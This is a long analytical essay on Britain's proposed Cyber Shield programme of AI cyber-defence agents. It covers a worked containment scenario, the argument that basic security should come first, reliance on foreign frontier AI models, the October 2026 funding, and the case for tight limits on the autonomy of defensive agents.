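2. **The blue agent prepares a containment.** It cannot patch the program, because it does not have the maker's code. It proposes to close the login page to the outside internet, and tries this on the test copy. The red agent attacks again and fails. *People can automate this step today for simple changes on a test copy.*
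3. **The blue agent changes the live server.** The trust also uses the program to receive scans from other hospitals, and closing the page might delay somebody's treatment. The agent has to know this, find another route for the scans and give its reasons. This is where reliable and explainable AI is needed. *No one can yet automate this step safely enough to leave out the person who approves it.*
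4. **The trust's agent warns the maker, the NCSC and agents at other organisations.** The message carries proof of who sent it. It tells the other organisations how to contain the flaw but leaves out how to exploit it, because an intruder hiding in any of the 900 networks might read it. Each receiving agent checks the message against its owner's rules. *No one can yet automate this step between organisations that do not already share a system.*
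5. **The NCSC scans the country for the program.** It finds 700 login pages that face the internet and sorts them by how important their owners are. The other 200 organisations use the program only internally, so the scan misses them. *People can automate this step today, once they know what to look for.*
6. **Blue agents at the other organisations search their records.** One of them, at a council, finds that somebody used the flaw nine days ago and that the server has been sending files to an unfamiliar domain ever since. The agent tells the others about the domain and cuts the server off. *People can automate the search today. No one can yet automate the whole step, from a warning at one organisation to the disconnection of another's server.*
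7. **The NCSC blocks the domain nationally.** The attacker can no longer use it to collect files from the council or from any victim that has not yet been found. *People can automate the block today. No one can yet safely automate the decision to block a domain on an agent's word alone.*
8. **The maker issues a patch and the organisations install it.** AI can help write the patch, but the maker has to make sure that it does not break the program for its customers. The trust installs it at night and reopens the login page. Some organisations run versions too old to patch, so they keep the page closed and plan a replacement. *No one can yet automate this step from beginning to end.*

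Suppose the automated steps took an hour in total and each organisation then took a day to approve the change to its own server. A scanner twice as fast would save a few minutes at most, while an owner's prior agreement to let the agent close this kind of page would save most of the day. Much of the benefit of Cyber Shield may therefore depend on what owners are willing to authorise in advance, which is partly a question of how well the agents work and partly of how tightly people should limit them.

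The attacker had been inside the council's systems for nine days before the red agent found the flaw, so even a fast response could not recover the files already lost. Cyber Shield would have helped the council most if a red agent somewhere had found the flaw two weeks earlier.

### The rollout

The NCSC summed up its plan as "test, iterate, scale". According to Computer Weekly, it would first work with network defenders in government and critical sectors, and try new capabilities where they would have the greatest and quickest effect. It would then move to what it called "commercially-scalable solutions".

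Starting with government makes sense because ministers have more control over departments than over private companies, and a department can try an agent on a less important system before anyone uses it in a power station. But success in government may not carry over to infrastructure. A department can usually restart an office server overnight, while a water company may have to keep its pumps running without a break on equipment that is decades old.

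"Commercially-scalable" could mean that companies would sell the finished tools, or only that the tools would be cheap enough for many organisations to run. The NCSC probably meant the first at least in part, since Haigh wrote of a "clear potential benefit to UK economic growth". That would also fit its policy of leaving work to the market where the market can do it. A small company outside the critical sectors might then buy a product that came out of Cyber Shield without ever dealing with Cyber Shield directly.

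The NCSC said government could not build or run the system alone. It invited universities, infrastructure operators, frontier labs and security companies to help, and said it was working with DSIT on ways for them to take part. The government broke up DSIT fifteen days later. DSIT's share of this work probably moved to the culture department with the rest of cyber policy, although Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* treats the new business department as DSIT's successor.

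### Five years, or no date at all

In May, some reports gave the project a five-year timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* attributes the figure to Keast-Butler, but it is not in her lecture, so GCHQ may have given it to journalists separately. According to The Record, the NCSC gave no timeline for the programme in July.

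The five-year estimate is unconfirmed. If it is right, the full system would be ready around 2031, three years after Horne expected attackers to be using AI against ageing infrastructure. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin reported.

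These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Cyber Shield could arrive in stages. The NCSC could extend its scanning and blocking fairly soon, while federated agents and autonomous repair might take years. The lack of a timetable is reasonable for research whose results nobody can predict, but harder to justify for the parts that already exist. Without a timetable, Parliament and the public cannot easily tell whether the programme is late.

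Funding for a first phase came in the autumn, but there were few signs that the hardest problems were close to being solved. In September, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC acknowledged the limits on defenders' use of AI but added that they could do much to prepare for it. In October it added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to help answer. Two of its staff, named only as Paul J and Brad A, wrote in introducing the chapter that frontier AI was "re-writing what is possible" for both attackers and defenders.

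The NCSC's Annual Review, published in November, puts Cyber Shield in its chapter on the future of cyber defence. The review covers the year to 31 August, which ended less than eight weeks after the design came out, so it was too early to report a finished system. Its one-line definition of the programme leaves out the search for vulnerabilities, which the July design had put first. This omission is weak evidence of a change of plan, but if the NCSC has moved detection and response forward, it has taken on some of the most difficult work earlier than it said it would, including the kind of automatic action that owners will be slowest to allow.

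## The view that basic security should come first

Most of the security practitioners who commented on the July design liked its aim, but several thought basic security should come first. In their experience, intruders usually get in because somebody chose a weak password, set up a server badly or never replaced an old system. They doubted that a national fleet of agents would fix any of these problems.

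Michael Jepson runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, looking for ways into other people's networks. He told Computer Weekly that testers commonly find weak passwords, bad settings and poor monitoring, although people instinctively blame outdated software. He said they also find that some organisations barely enforce multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. In his view, the organisations suffering breaches today were mostly "failing to get the basics right", and few had faced the sophisticated AI attacks Cyber Shield is supposed to counter. The NCSC said in July that it had yet to see a fully autonomous attack, which supports his point about AI attacks.

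Michael Adjej, director of system engineering at Illumio, said most of the organisations behind essential services still depend on old infrastructure and slow patching, so their defences "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". He also warned that agents could amplify existing weaknesses. For example, if a hospital's list of user accounts still includes people who left years ago, a blue agent that relies on the list may mistake an intruder using one of their accounts for a member of staff.

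Pete Luban of AttackIQ partly shares this view. He agreed that unpatched systems and exposed access points still give attackers opportunities, but added that security teams "cannot wait until AI-driven attacks are fully mature" before they adapt.

These men work for companies that sell security, as does Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, whose argument comes next. Illumio's software divides networks into compartments and AttackIQ's software tests defences, so both firms could gain if the government spent more on fundamentals. Their comments were also quick reactions for journalists, and outsiders cannot check the client work behind them.

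Still, government agencies that don't sell security products give much the same diagnosis. NCSC New Zealand regularly sees attackers get in through poor patching, weak credentials and misconfigured systems. Britain's NCSC wrote in its 2025 annual report that criminals "continue to exploit basic weaknesses", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), part of the British agency's latest Annual Review, still recommends the fundamentals as the best way to repel many commodity attacks, which are cheap and common.

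### Krell's argument

Krell, a senior director at Suzu Labs, made the most detailed case. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, quotes it at length. It goes roughly like this:

1. The NCSC concedes in its July post that "many attacks still succeed because of basic vulnerabilities", including unsupported systems, late updates and weak control over who has access.
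2. In the same post it proposes autonomous agents to fix those problems.
3. An agent cannot "fix a vulnerability on a system you don't know exists", and many operators of critical infrastructure do not know what they have.
4. The agents will therefore fail where the country most needs them, unless the government first pays for the basics.

The first two steps do not contradict each other, though Krell said the July post "contains its own rebuttal". An agency can admit that a problem is widespread and still propose a machine to deal with it. The NCSC presented the weaknesses as a reason for urgency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it said that AI-assisted attacks were more likely to succeed because many organisations fell short of its Cyber Assessment Framework, the standard it uses to judge their security.

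The third step matters more. The American cyber security agency CISA gives government bodies the same warning: "You can't patch what you don't know you have." Krell was thinking mainly of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. He cited a government-commissioned study of the routers and switches that connect these computers to office networks. He said these devices routinely go unpatched because neither the office IT team nor the engineers regard them as theirs.

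Taken literally, the third step is too strong, because software is quite good at finding forgotten machines. An agent watching traffic on the water company's network could notice an unlisted switch as soon as it carried data. Establishing who is responsible for the switch is harder. Under the July design, each organisation decides what its agents may do, so someone must allow the agent to update the switch and perhaps cut off the pumps' controls for a few minutes. If each team thinks the other owns the switch, neither will give permission. A better AI model would not help much with this, but a manager might quickly decide which team is responsible.

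Krell got some of the background wrong. He credited the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, with finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology (old systems still in use). That estimate, 28%, comes from the *Government Cyber Action Plan*. He also said the government had "admitted years of cyber policy had failed", which is close to the headline of The Record's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset*. Ministers admitted in the plan to "historical underinvestment" and to a target they could not meet, which is serious but narrower. His complaint that Cyber Shield had no budget was fair in July but has been out of date since October.

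### Old systems in government

The NCSC wants to try Cyber Shield first in government and critical sectors, so the state of government computers is a good test of Krell's argument. The main evidence is in the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 of their most critical IT systems under a new scheme called GovAssure, and independent reviewers checked 58 of those systems. The results showed significant gaps. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including asset management (knowing which machines and software you have), protective monitoring (watching them for signs of intruders) and response planning. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

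This strongly supports Krell, because a blue agent would depend on all of these controls and the reviewers examined the departments' most important systems.

The older systems were probably worse. In March 2024 departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. GovAssure did not cover legacy systems, because many of its recommended controls would not have suited them. Ministers wrote in the Action Plan that such systems "often cannot be defended by modern cyber security measures". If a program's maker no longer issues patches, a blue agent can only contain the program's flaws.

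Funding and staffing were also problems. After its 2021 spending review, the government set aside £1.3 billion for departments' cyber security and legacy IT, but from January 2023 some departments significantly cut their security programmes to pay for other things. Departments struggled to hire, too. In 2023–24 about a third of central government's cyber security posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff, and 70% of the security architects in post were temporary.

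These figures are more than two years old, and some departments have presumably improved since. They also leave out councils and private companies, so they do not show how well a water company knows its own network.

### What businesses lack

The best source on businesses is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published eight days after Jarvis spoke in Glasgow. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Of the businesses, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, and 38% had experienced phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing.

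Many firms lacked simple protections. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, although the NCSC says attackers now exploit new flaws within days of disclosure. But large businesses did much better than the average:

| Share of businesses that | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| require two-factor authentication | 47% | 90% |
| restrict administrator rights | 73% | 96% |
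| have a password policy | 74% | 96% |
| review the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 69% |

The first column fits Jepson's account well. It is less useful as an argument against Cyber Shield, because very small firms strongly influence its figures and nobody has proposed national defence agents for businesses of that size. The second column is closer to the organisations the shield is for. Most of the basics are in place there, at least nominally, but a company that requires a second proof of identity may still exempt the old system that an intruder would choose.

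The last row does not show that the controls are ineffective, because large companies attract more attacks and are better at noticing them, and DSIT counted attacks as well as successful breaches. DSIT also did not establish which missing control, if any, had let each attacker in. Some other evidence suggests that basic controls help. Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, according to techUK (2026), although careful firms may be more likely to get certified.

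The bigger limitation is that businesses could report only the attacks they had noticed. The figures would therefore miss most intruders of the kind Horne described, who break in quietly and wait for a conflict. The attacks that businesses did report also typically cost little, with the median business putting the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0. The survey is therefore good evidence about everyday attacks, but not about how an enemy state would get into a power company.

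### How the attackers got into Marks and Spencer

The retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) expected the 2025 attack on the company to reduce its profits by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs what he could about the attack that July, in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

According to Norman, the attackers got in on 17 April by "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person whose details they had, and a third party was involved. M&S discovered the intrusion on 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. The shutdown did much of the damage to its business. Online sales stopped for weeks, costing M&S roughly £10 million in profit each week.

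Norman denied that M&S had left a back door open. He said it had password controls and dual-factor authentication, and had trebled its security staff to 80 over two or three years. But about 50,000 people worked on its systems, and an attacker had to fool only one of them. Once the attackers were inside, the company's mixture of old and new technology made it harder to confine them to one part of the network. Even so, another M&S executive said more than half of the systems were unaffected at the height of the attack.

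Norman had an obvious interest in making the attack sound hard to prevent, and the police investigation limited what he could say. If his account is right, M&S only partly supports the basics-first view. The attackers got in through a failure of process, which Jepson said an AI agent would not flag. A red agent testing software would probably have missed it, unless its owner had also let it try to deceive the staff. M&S's old systems support Adjej's warning, but the company lost control of its network even though it had most of the standard protections and was spending more on security.

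The timing of the attack also gives some support to Cyber Shield. The attackers were inside M&S's systems for about two days before the company noticed them, and a blue agent might have spotted their movements sooner. M&S told the authorities on the Sunday "or when they were back to work after Easter", in Norman's words, and relied on the NCSC to warn other retailers. Agents that exchanged warnings directly could have done so during the bank holiday weekend.

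### Old weaknesses are getting cheaper to find

Supporters of the programme can accept nearly all of this evidence and still want the agents. A badly configured server at a small council may have been safe for ten years because no capable attacker looked at it. According to the NCSC, AI can cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, so the council's old mistake becomes dangerous even though the server has not changed. In *Cyber chief*, a November news release, the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed in this way.

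On this view, basic security and automated defence complement each other. A blue agent works better on a well-kept network, and it can do some of the upkeep itself, such as checking thousands of settings every night, which few security teams have time to do. AISI and the NCSC put this kind of hardening first among their proposed uses of AI. Jepson was probably wrong to group configuration failures with process failures, because an automated tool can find bad settings much more easily than it can detect a convincing impostor.

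Supporters can also point out that the government is already paying for the basics in the public sector. The Action Plan, published in January 2026, came with more than £210 million for a central Government Cyber Unit. The unit is to set standards for departments, check their progress and provide shared services, and it has until April 2027 to build its main functions. The government has run its trials of frontier AI under the same plan, as *When AI leaves the lab* describes, so ministers are at least treating basic security and AI as compatible.

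This part of the reply is only half right. The £210 million pays for the centre, but the plan tells departments to "urgently invest in replacing legacy systems" from their own budgets, and some had already moved security money in those budgets to other priorities. The new money is also only roughly a tenth of what the government estimated it spent on keeping legacy systems running in 2019, which was nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, as of November, a House of Lords committee had recently attacked the government's preparations and a survey of MPs was also critical.

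### What to pay for first

None of the four practitioners wanted the government to abandon Cyber Shield. Jepson called it "a welcome ambition", and even Krell mainly wanted the government to announce funded plans for the basics alongside it. The practitioners and the NCSC disagree about the order of spending.

At the national level, basic security and AI defence compete less than this view suggests. If the Treasury had instead given departments the £130 million in October's budget to spend on old computers, it would have covered about three weeks of the cost of running legacy systems in 2019. Delaying research on how agents might trust each other would also do little for basic security, because the researchers would not otherwise be replacing hospital servers.

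A single organisation does have to choose between basic security and AI defence, because the same few people have to do both jobs. Suppose a hospital trust has three security engineers. They could spend the winter preparing records for a blue agent and approving its changes, or enforcing multi-factor authentication everywhere and isolating the oldest machines. They should probably do the basic work first, since it would help against today's attackers and make the agent work better afterwards.

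The critics' case is therefore stronger as an argument for setting conditions on who gets the agents, and when, than for delaying their development. The NCSC could require an organisation to have a reliable list of its machines and properly enforced multi-factor authentication before joining. But the organisations furthest from meeting those conditions would wait longest for help, and some of them run the systems that AI has made easiest to attack.

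## Who should build it: foreign AI companies or British ones

Cyber Shield's agents will need AI models to run on, and American companies own the best ones. Yet the programme would use frontier AI to create a "national, sovereign defence capability", according to Conventus Law. A sovereign capability is normally one that a country can use without another's permission, but Britain mostly rents its frontier AI. Even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.

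Some argue that the state must work with the frontier labs because only they have good enough models. Others argue that a defence that depends on a foreign model is not really sovereign, because the model's owner can raise its price, restrict it or withdraw it. They also worry that a partnership with a few very large companies would concentrate the market and shut out small British firms.

### The case for working with the labs

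In April Jarvis asked the AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour". The argument for asking them goes roughly like this:

1. Some attackers will use the most capable models they can get.
2. A defender with a weaker model will miss flaws that those attackers find.
3. Only the frontier labs have the most capable models, and Britain cannot build an equivalent in time.
4. Britain therefore has to work with the labs.

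The second step is most convincing for red agents, because a weaker model might well have missed the decades-old flaws that Claude Mythos found. Much of a blue agent's work is easier. A cheaper model could check whether a hospital has switched on multi-factor authentication, and ordinary software can search login records for a known malicious address. So the argument gives Britain a good reason to use the labs' models to find new flaws, but a much weaker reason to use them for everything else.

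The third step is hard to dispute. The government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April to invest in British companies (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*), and the Treasury promised another £60 million in October. But the fund has to spread its money among many firms, while a single frontier lab can spend billions of pounds a year. Britain might produce excellent specialised models this way, but it is very unlikely to produce a rival to the best general-purpose ones before the attacks that Horne expects by 2028.

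The government is already acting as if the argument were right. Two pilots used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In October ministers decided to extend the work without waiting for a British model.

### What the owner of a model can do

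Suppose all 900 organisations in the file-transfer example run their blue agents on one American company's model, which stays in the company's own data centres. When the hospital trust's agent detects a strange login, it sends the details to those data centres and waits for an answer. This gives the company several kinds of power over British defences, even if it never wants to use them.

The model's supplier can raise the price. Agents would also use the model most during a large attack, so a trust that pays by use could receive its biggest bill while it is dealing with one. A long contract with a spending cap would solve most of this.

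The company that supplies the model can restrict what it does. A red agent that sends malformed login requests to a test server looks very much like a criminal doing the same thing to a real one. If the company tightened its filters against misuse, the model might start to refuse both. The company could exempt approved customers, but it would then be choosing which British organisations could test their own systems properly.

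A lab can also withdraw its model. Labs regularly retire old models, and the American government could one day limit exports of the most capable ones. A lab might also withdraw a model on British advice. In the Cabinet Office announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the labs that if they could not adequately control a system's risks they should "not release the system". That is sensible advice, but the government should also make sure that British hospitals can cope if a lab follows it.

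Britain has long relied on foreign technology, and the hospital trust's computers very probably run an American operating system. Those computers would still work if the maker stopped selling the system, but the trust would lose access to an AI model in a supplier's data centre as soon as the supplier closed its account. American companies have strong commercial reasons not to cut off hospitals in an allied country, though. A gradual squeeze, in which the price rises or other customers get the newest models first, is probably more likely than a sudden withdrawal.

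### Small firms and shared weaknesses

Relying on one model is partly a security problem. If 900 blue agents run on the same model, they are likely to share many blind spots. An attacker who learned to hide the use of a stolen password from one agent could try the same method on the other 899. Using several competing models would make this harder, but organisations would need to test more combinations before trusting any of them.

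It is also an economic problem. A lab that works inside the programme from the start learns what the government wants and helps decide what counts as a good defence, so a small British company that bids two years later may find that the requirements fit the lab's product. In his April call, Jarvis did not say who would own what the partners built, who would be liable if it failed or how either side could leave.

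Helping small British firms and reducing dependence on foreign models are separate aims, although people often argue for both at once. If a ten-person company in Leeds sold a hospital trust a blue agent that sent every question to an American model, the company would benefit, but the trust would depend on the foreign model as much as before. One large British supplier with its own model could end that dependence and still leave no room for the Leeds company.

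Pressure for a clearer policy grew before the October Budget. Technology executives warned the Chancellor, John Healey, that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a comprehensive sovereign strategy (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). Some of them would presumably gain from such a strategy, but ministers had made similar arguments. Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, had argued against leaving other countries "to shape and own this technology" (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). In the same speech, she said she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. These aims conflict in the short term, since the fastest way to adopt AI is usually to buy existing products.

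### What "sovereign" could mean

A defence made of AI agents has at least five parts that a country might want to control: the model, the computing hardware, the data, the agents and the authority to act. Britain firmly controls the authority to act and has good control of the data. It could control the agents if it chose to, but it does not control the best models or the supply of chips they run on.

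In the strictest sense, a sovereign model is one that Britain trains itself. A looser definition would include a licensed copy running on government machines. The lab that made it could refuse to supply the next version, but the copy would keep working. The July design does not specify which arrangement the NCSC wants.

There are also open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, so even a weaker model could be a useful reserve. But Chinese companies publish many of these models, and the NCSC would have to check one very carefully for hidden weaknesses before using it to look for Chinese state hackers.

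Machines in a British data centre are under British law and within reach of British engineers. The October Budget gave critical data centres priority access to the electricity grid (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). The government has also tried to help British hardware firms. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves announced a £150 million investment by the British Business Bank in a fund for technology companies, including makers of AI hardware. She said the Sovereign AI Unit had already given six companies access to computing power.

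The October package adds money for chip design in Edinburgh, but designing chips doesn't give Britain the capacity to manufacture them, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Britain can therefore control where its cyber defence runs and who has access to the building, but it will still have to import most of the equipment inside.

Britain is strongest in **data**. GCHQ has its own intelligence on attackers, and British organisations hold the records of their own networks. But when an agent sends details of a suspicious login to a foreign-hosted model, some of that data leaves their direct control. A contract can forbid the company hosting the model to keep it. For classified intelligence, the government would probably want the model on its own machines, so its control of the data partly depends on whether it can get a model to run there.

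**The agents.** An agent combines a model with instructions, tools, a memory of past events and permission to use certain systems. British companies can build these other parts, and can design them so that one model can replace another. Engineers would have to repeat their safety tests with each replacement, because an agent that behaved well with one model may misread an instruction or overreact with the next. The government will need people who can do this. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the NCSC's new centre in Manchester is to train the government's AI and cyber specialists.

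Under the July design, British organisations decide what their agents may do, within limits that the government and regulators can set. A foreign lab would have no right to disconnect a hospital server, but it could stop an agent from acting by refusing to process its requests. So unless someone had tampered with the model, the lab could disable the defence much more easily than misuse it.

Ministers seem to want control of some parts and access to the rest. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The word "entirely" leaves room for a good deal of reliance, which fits Keast-Butler's view that a sovereign system need not be British-made.

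A useful test would be how quickly the NCSC could switch to a tested replacement if Cyber Shield's main model became unavailable. Renting the best model would be a reasonable risk if the switch took no more than a day, but the programme would not really be sovereign if switching took a year.

### What the labs did after April

No frontier lab appears to have publicly joined Cyber Shield by early December. The Treasury named no lab as a Cyber Shield partner in its October announcement, although it did name labs for the biosecurity project on the same list. GCHQ may have private agreements, since Keast-Butler said in May that it had "new partnerships" with frontier labs. Secrecy would be normal for work that uses classified intelligence, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the labs accepted Jarvis's invitation, refused it or are still discussing the terms.

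OpenAI and Anthropic did make a public commitment on biology. They have promised up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury describes the whole sum as "AI model credits", but Ingham, citing the Cabinet Office, says it also covers computing power and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company, will collaborate on research. According to Ingham, the lab will be an independent non-profit, which may make it easier for rival companies to support than a programme run by part of an intelligence agency.

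A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's model. The company keeps the model and decides how much each credit is worth, so a gift valued at £100 million may cost it much less. When the credits run out, the customer has to pay or find another model. If the labs offered Cyber Shield the same arrangement, it would be cheap at first but wouldn't reduce dependence on them.

Anthropic also controlled who could use Mythos. It did not put the model on general sale in April, but gave selected organisations access under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. The launch partners it named were mostly large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. This was a cautious way to handle a model that could also help attackers, but it meant that a private company in San Francisco decided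 who could begin repairs first. A British water company, for example, had no right to access.

AISI did get to test Mythos. In October, the Cabinet Office said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers "and the US Government". It did not explain what the US government contributed. If the US had a say in when AISI received the models, Britain's knowledge of the newest systems already depends partly on the US. AISI's access was also for testing, which is different from permission to run a model on every critical network in the country.

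The labs had defensive products before Jarvis's call. In October 2025 OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes repairs, and Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, which writes patches. Organisations can get a lab's help through these products without joining a national programme. The labs therefore have less reason to build something specifically for Britain, unless the government can offer them intelligence or access to infrastructure that ordinary customers cannot.

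### The October money

The government's spending is the clearest sign of how it is choosing between foreign and British companies. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced £60 million for Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security firms and money for early work on a regulatory sandbox. Another £70 million will create the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre.

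Both main amounts survived to Budget day, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. They are part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, which includes:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| NERV Centre | £70 million |
| Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Further money for the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
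| Sovereign AI's research and development procurement scheme | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for AI systems that escape their intended controls | £40 million |
| Cyber security in public services, including hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |

Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre together get a little under a fifth of the package. That is more than five times the £24 million for security in public services, which will not please people who want the basics to come first.

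The Treasury announcement does not say which years the £60 million and £70 million cover, though it gives an annual figure for a study of AI and jobs. If the government spends Cyber Shield's £60 million over three years, as it plans to do with April's £90 million, the programme will have £20 million a year. If it spends the money in one year, the programme will need more almost immediately. Martin's report that the £60 million is for a first phase suggests that ministers expect to pay for later ones. The government has yet to hold its next spending review, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and Cyber Shield will probably have to compete with other programmes for money there.

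The January plan for the security of government's own services came with £210 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK bets £210M on cybersecurity to unlock digital government* (2026). Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre together have £130 million, about three-fifths as much, although they are also meant to protect critical infrastructure and much of the economy. That is less than the £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity lab, if one accepts the companies' own prices.

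The challenge fund is a real concession to British firms, since it gets about 42% of Cyber Shield's money. But the Treasury does not say in its short description whether the winners must use British models, keep their data in Britain or be able to change suppliers. Without such conditions, the fund could easily pay British companies to build agents on American models. That might still be worth doing, because Britain would gain control of the agents, but American companies would still control the models.

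British firms can also seek money from a £100 million competition, which the government launched on 31 August for British AI companies that work on public problems. According to *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, its aims include better cyber resilience, NHS productivity and national security. A small security firm would therefore have to share the money with companies in other fields.

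Such a firm also needs a customer more than it needs investment. A hospital may hesitate to let an unknown company's agent change its network, however much money the company has raised. A contract from Cyber Shield, followed by a successful trial in a government department, would do more to persuade the hospital.

### What the NERV Centre is for

The Treasury says the NERV Centre will use AI tools "to identify cyber vulnerabilities across our critical infrastructure and the economy". Martin reports that it will be part of the NCSC. As described, it would do much of the national-level scanning set out in the July design, and perhaps some of the red agents' work.

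This may explain why the NCSC's Annual Review left the search for vulnerabilities out of its definition of Cyber Shield. The government may have split the original idea in two, with NERV to find weaknesses and Cyber Shield to detect intruders and respond. The separate budgets fit this reading. But the Treasury has not said how the two will work together, and a red agent's findings are most useful when they go straight to a blue agent.

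In April, Jarvis spoke of protecting the country's most critical networks. NERV is also to cover "the economy", so it could include a carmaker such as Jaguar Land Rover, which would probably have been outside the shield he described.

Wider coverage would help when one flaw affects many organisations at once. Stan reports that flaws known as PHP2Shell pushed government websites across Europe offline in the week before the Treasury's announcement. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. A centre that already knew which British organisations had vulnerable servers could warn the most important ones within hours.

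NERV's remit is to identify vulnerabilities, with no mention of repairing them, which already takes longer than finding them. Galbraith argues that the success of NERV and Cyber Shield will depend on execution as well as technology, and calls this a readiness problem.

The choice of model could also matter most for NERV, because its results would show unrepaired weaknesses in British infrastructure. If the centre used a model in a foreign company's data centre, much of the information needed to identify those weaknesses would pass through the company's machines. The NCSC could reduce the risk by running the model itself or by splitting the work so that no supplier saw very much of it. In its description, the Treasury does not say which models NERV will use or where they will run.

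### How the Ministry of Defence is buying

On 7 July, the day the NCSC published the Cyber Shield design, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) told suppliers about Programme FRONTIER, a plan to use frontier AI throughout defence. It will focus first on reducing cyber risk on the ministry's own networks. The MOD's *UK3* notice estimates the programme's total value at about £100 million and its first contracts at about £8 million. The larger figure covers several years and many uses besides cyber security, so it can't be compared directly with Cyber Shield's £60 million.

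The MOD wants products for its security operations centres, where staff watch its networks for attacks. It asks for tools that are ready to use or could be within months, not proposals to develop new capabilities or demonstrations on imitation systems. In April Jarvis had told the security industry that critical infrastructure needed more than off-the-shelf products. These parts of government approach the problem differently, but their positions can be reconciled because a military operations centre has trained staff on duty and a water company may have none.

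FRONTIER treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. The ministry prefers services hosted in Britain, and may give lower scores to products that rely on services hosted or controlled abroad. A bidder can still use a foreign model, but it should offer "a clear roadmap towards sovereign control or operation". This is a sensible compromise because the armed forces could use the best tools now, while the supplier would have to explain how Britain could later run them without the supplier. But the ministry could still relax these preferences, since the notice says only that it "may" apply them and describes the criteria as open to discussion with suppliers.

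The MOD also says it will give lower scores to products that improve the understanding of risk without demonstrably reducing it. NERV would do badly by that standard if it only found vulnerabilities, however many it found. The government could apply this test by publishing how many of NERV's findings the owners had fixed and how long the fixes took.

The MOD also says it wants small and medium-sized firms to take part. It is considering several suppliers at once, does not require previous defence work and invited newcomers to an industry day on 17 July. But some of its other demands favour larger companies. A small firm would need a product mature enough for live military networks, evidence that it would not disrupt them and a place on the government's purchasing list for AI suppliers. If it used an American model, it would also need to plan for a change that the model's owner might not allow.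 Large companies can afford to do this work before they know whether they will win. For a small firm, a share of £8 million may not justify the effort unless it can reuse the work in a bid for Cyber Shield, and the government has not announced common requirements for the two programmes.

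## The view that defensive agents need tight limits

Whoever supplies Cyber Shield's models, each organisation will have to decide what its agents may do without human approval. The most forceful official case for caution came from Dave Chismon of the NCSC, the agency building the programme. In a September post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, he argued that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do.

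### Why mistakes cost defenders more

A criminal who sends an agent to break into the hospital trust's file-transfer server can let it fail a hundred times. Each failure uses a little computing time and carries a small risk of detection. When an attempt works, the server runs the agent's command, which immediately confirms the break-in.

The trust's blue agent might make a hundred good changes to a server and then wrongly close the connection that brings in scans from other hospitals. Doctors would lose access to those scans despite the earlier good changes.

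Martin reports that Chismon put this down partly to feedback. An attacker can tell whether an exploit has worked, but defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state". If a defensive agent closes a login page and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Defenders also work on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can take down the VPN, the encrypted link that staff use to reach the network from outside.

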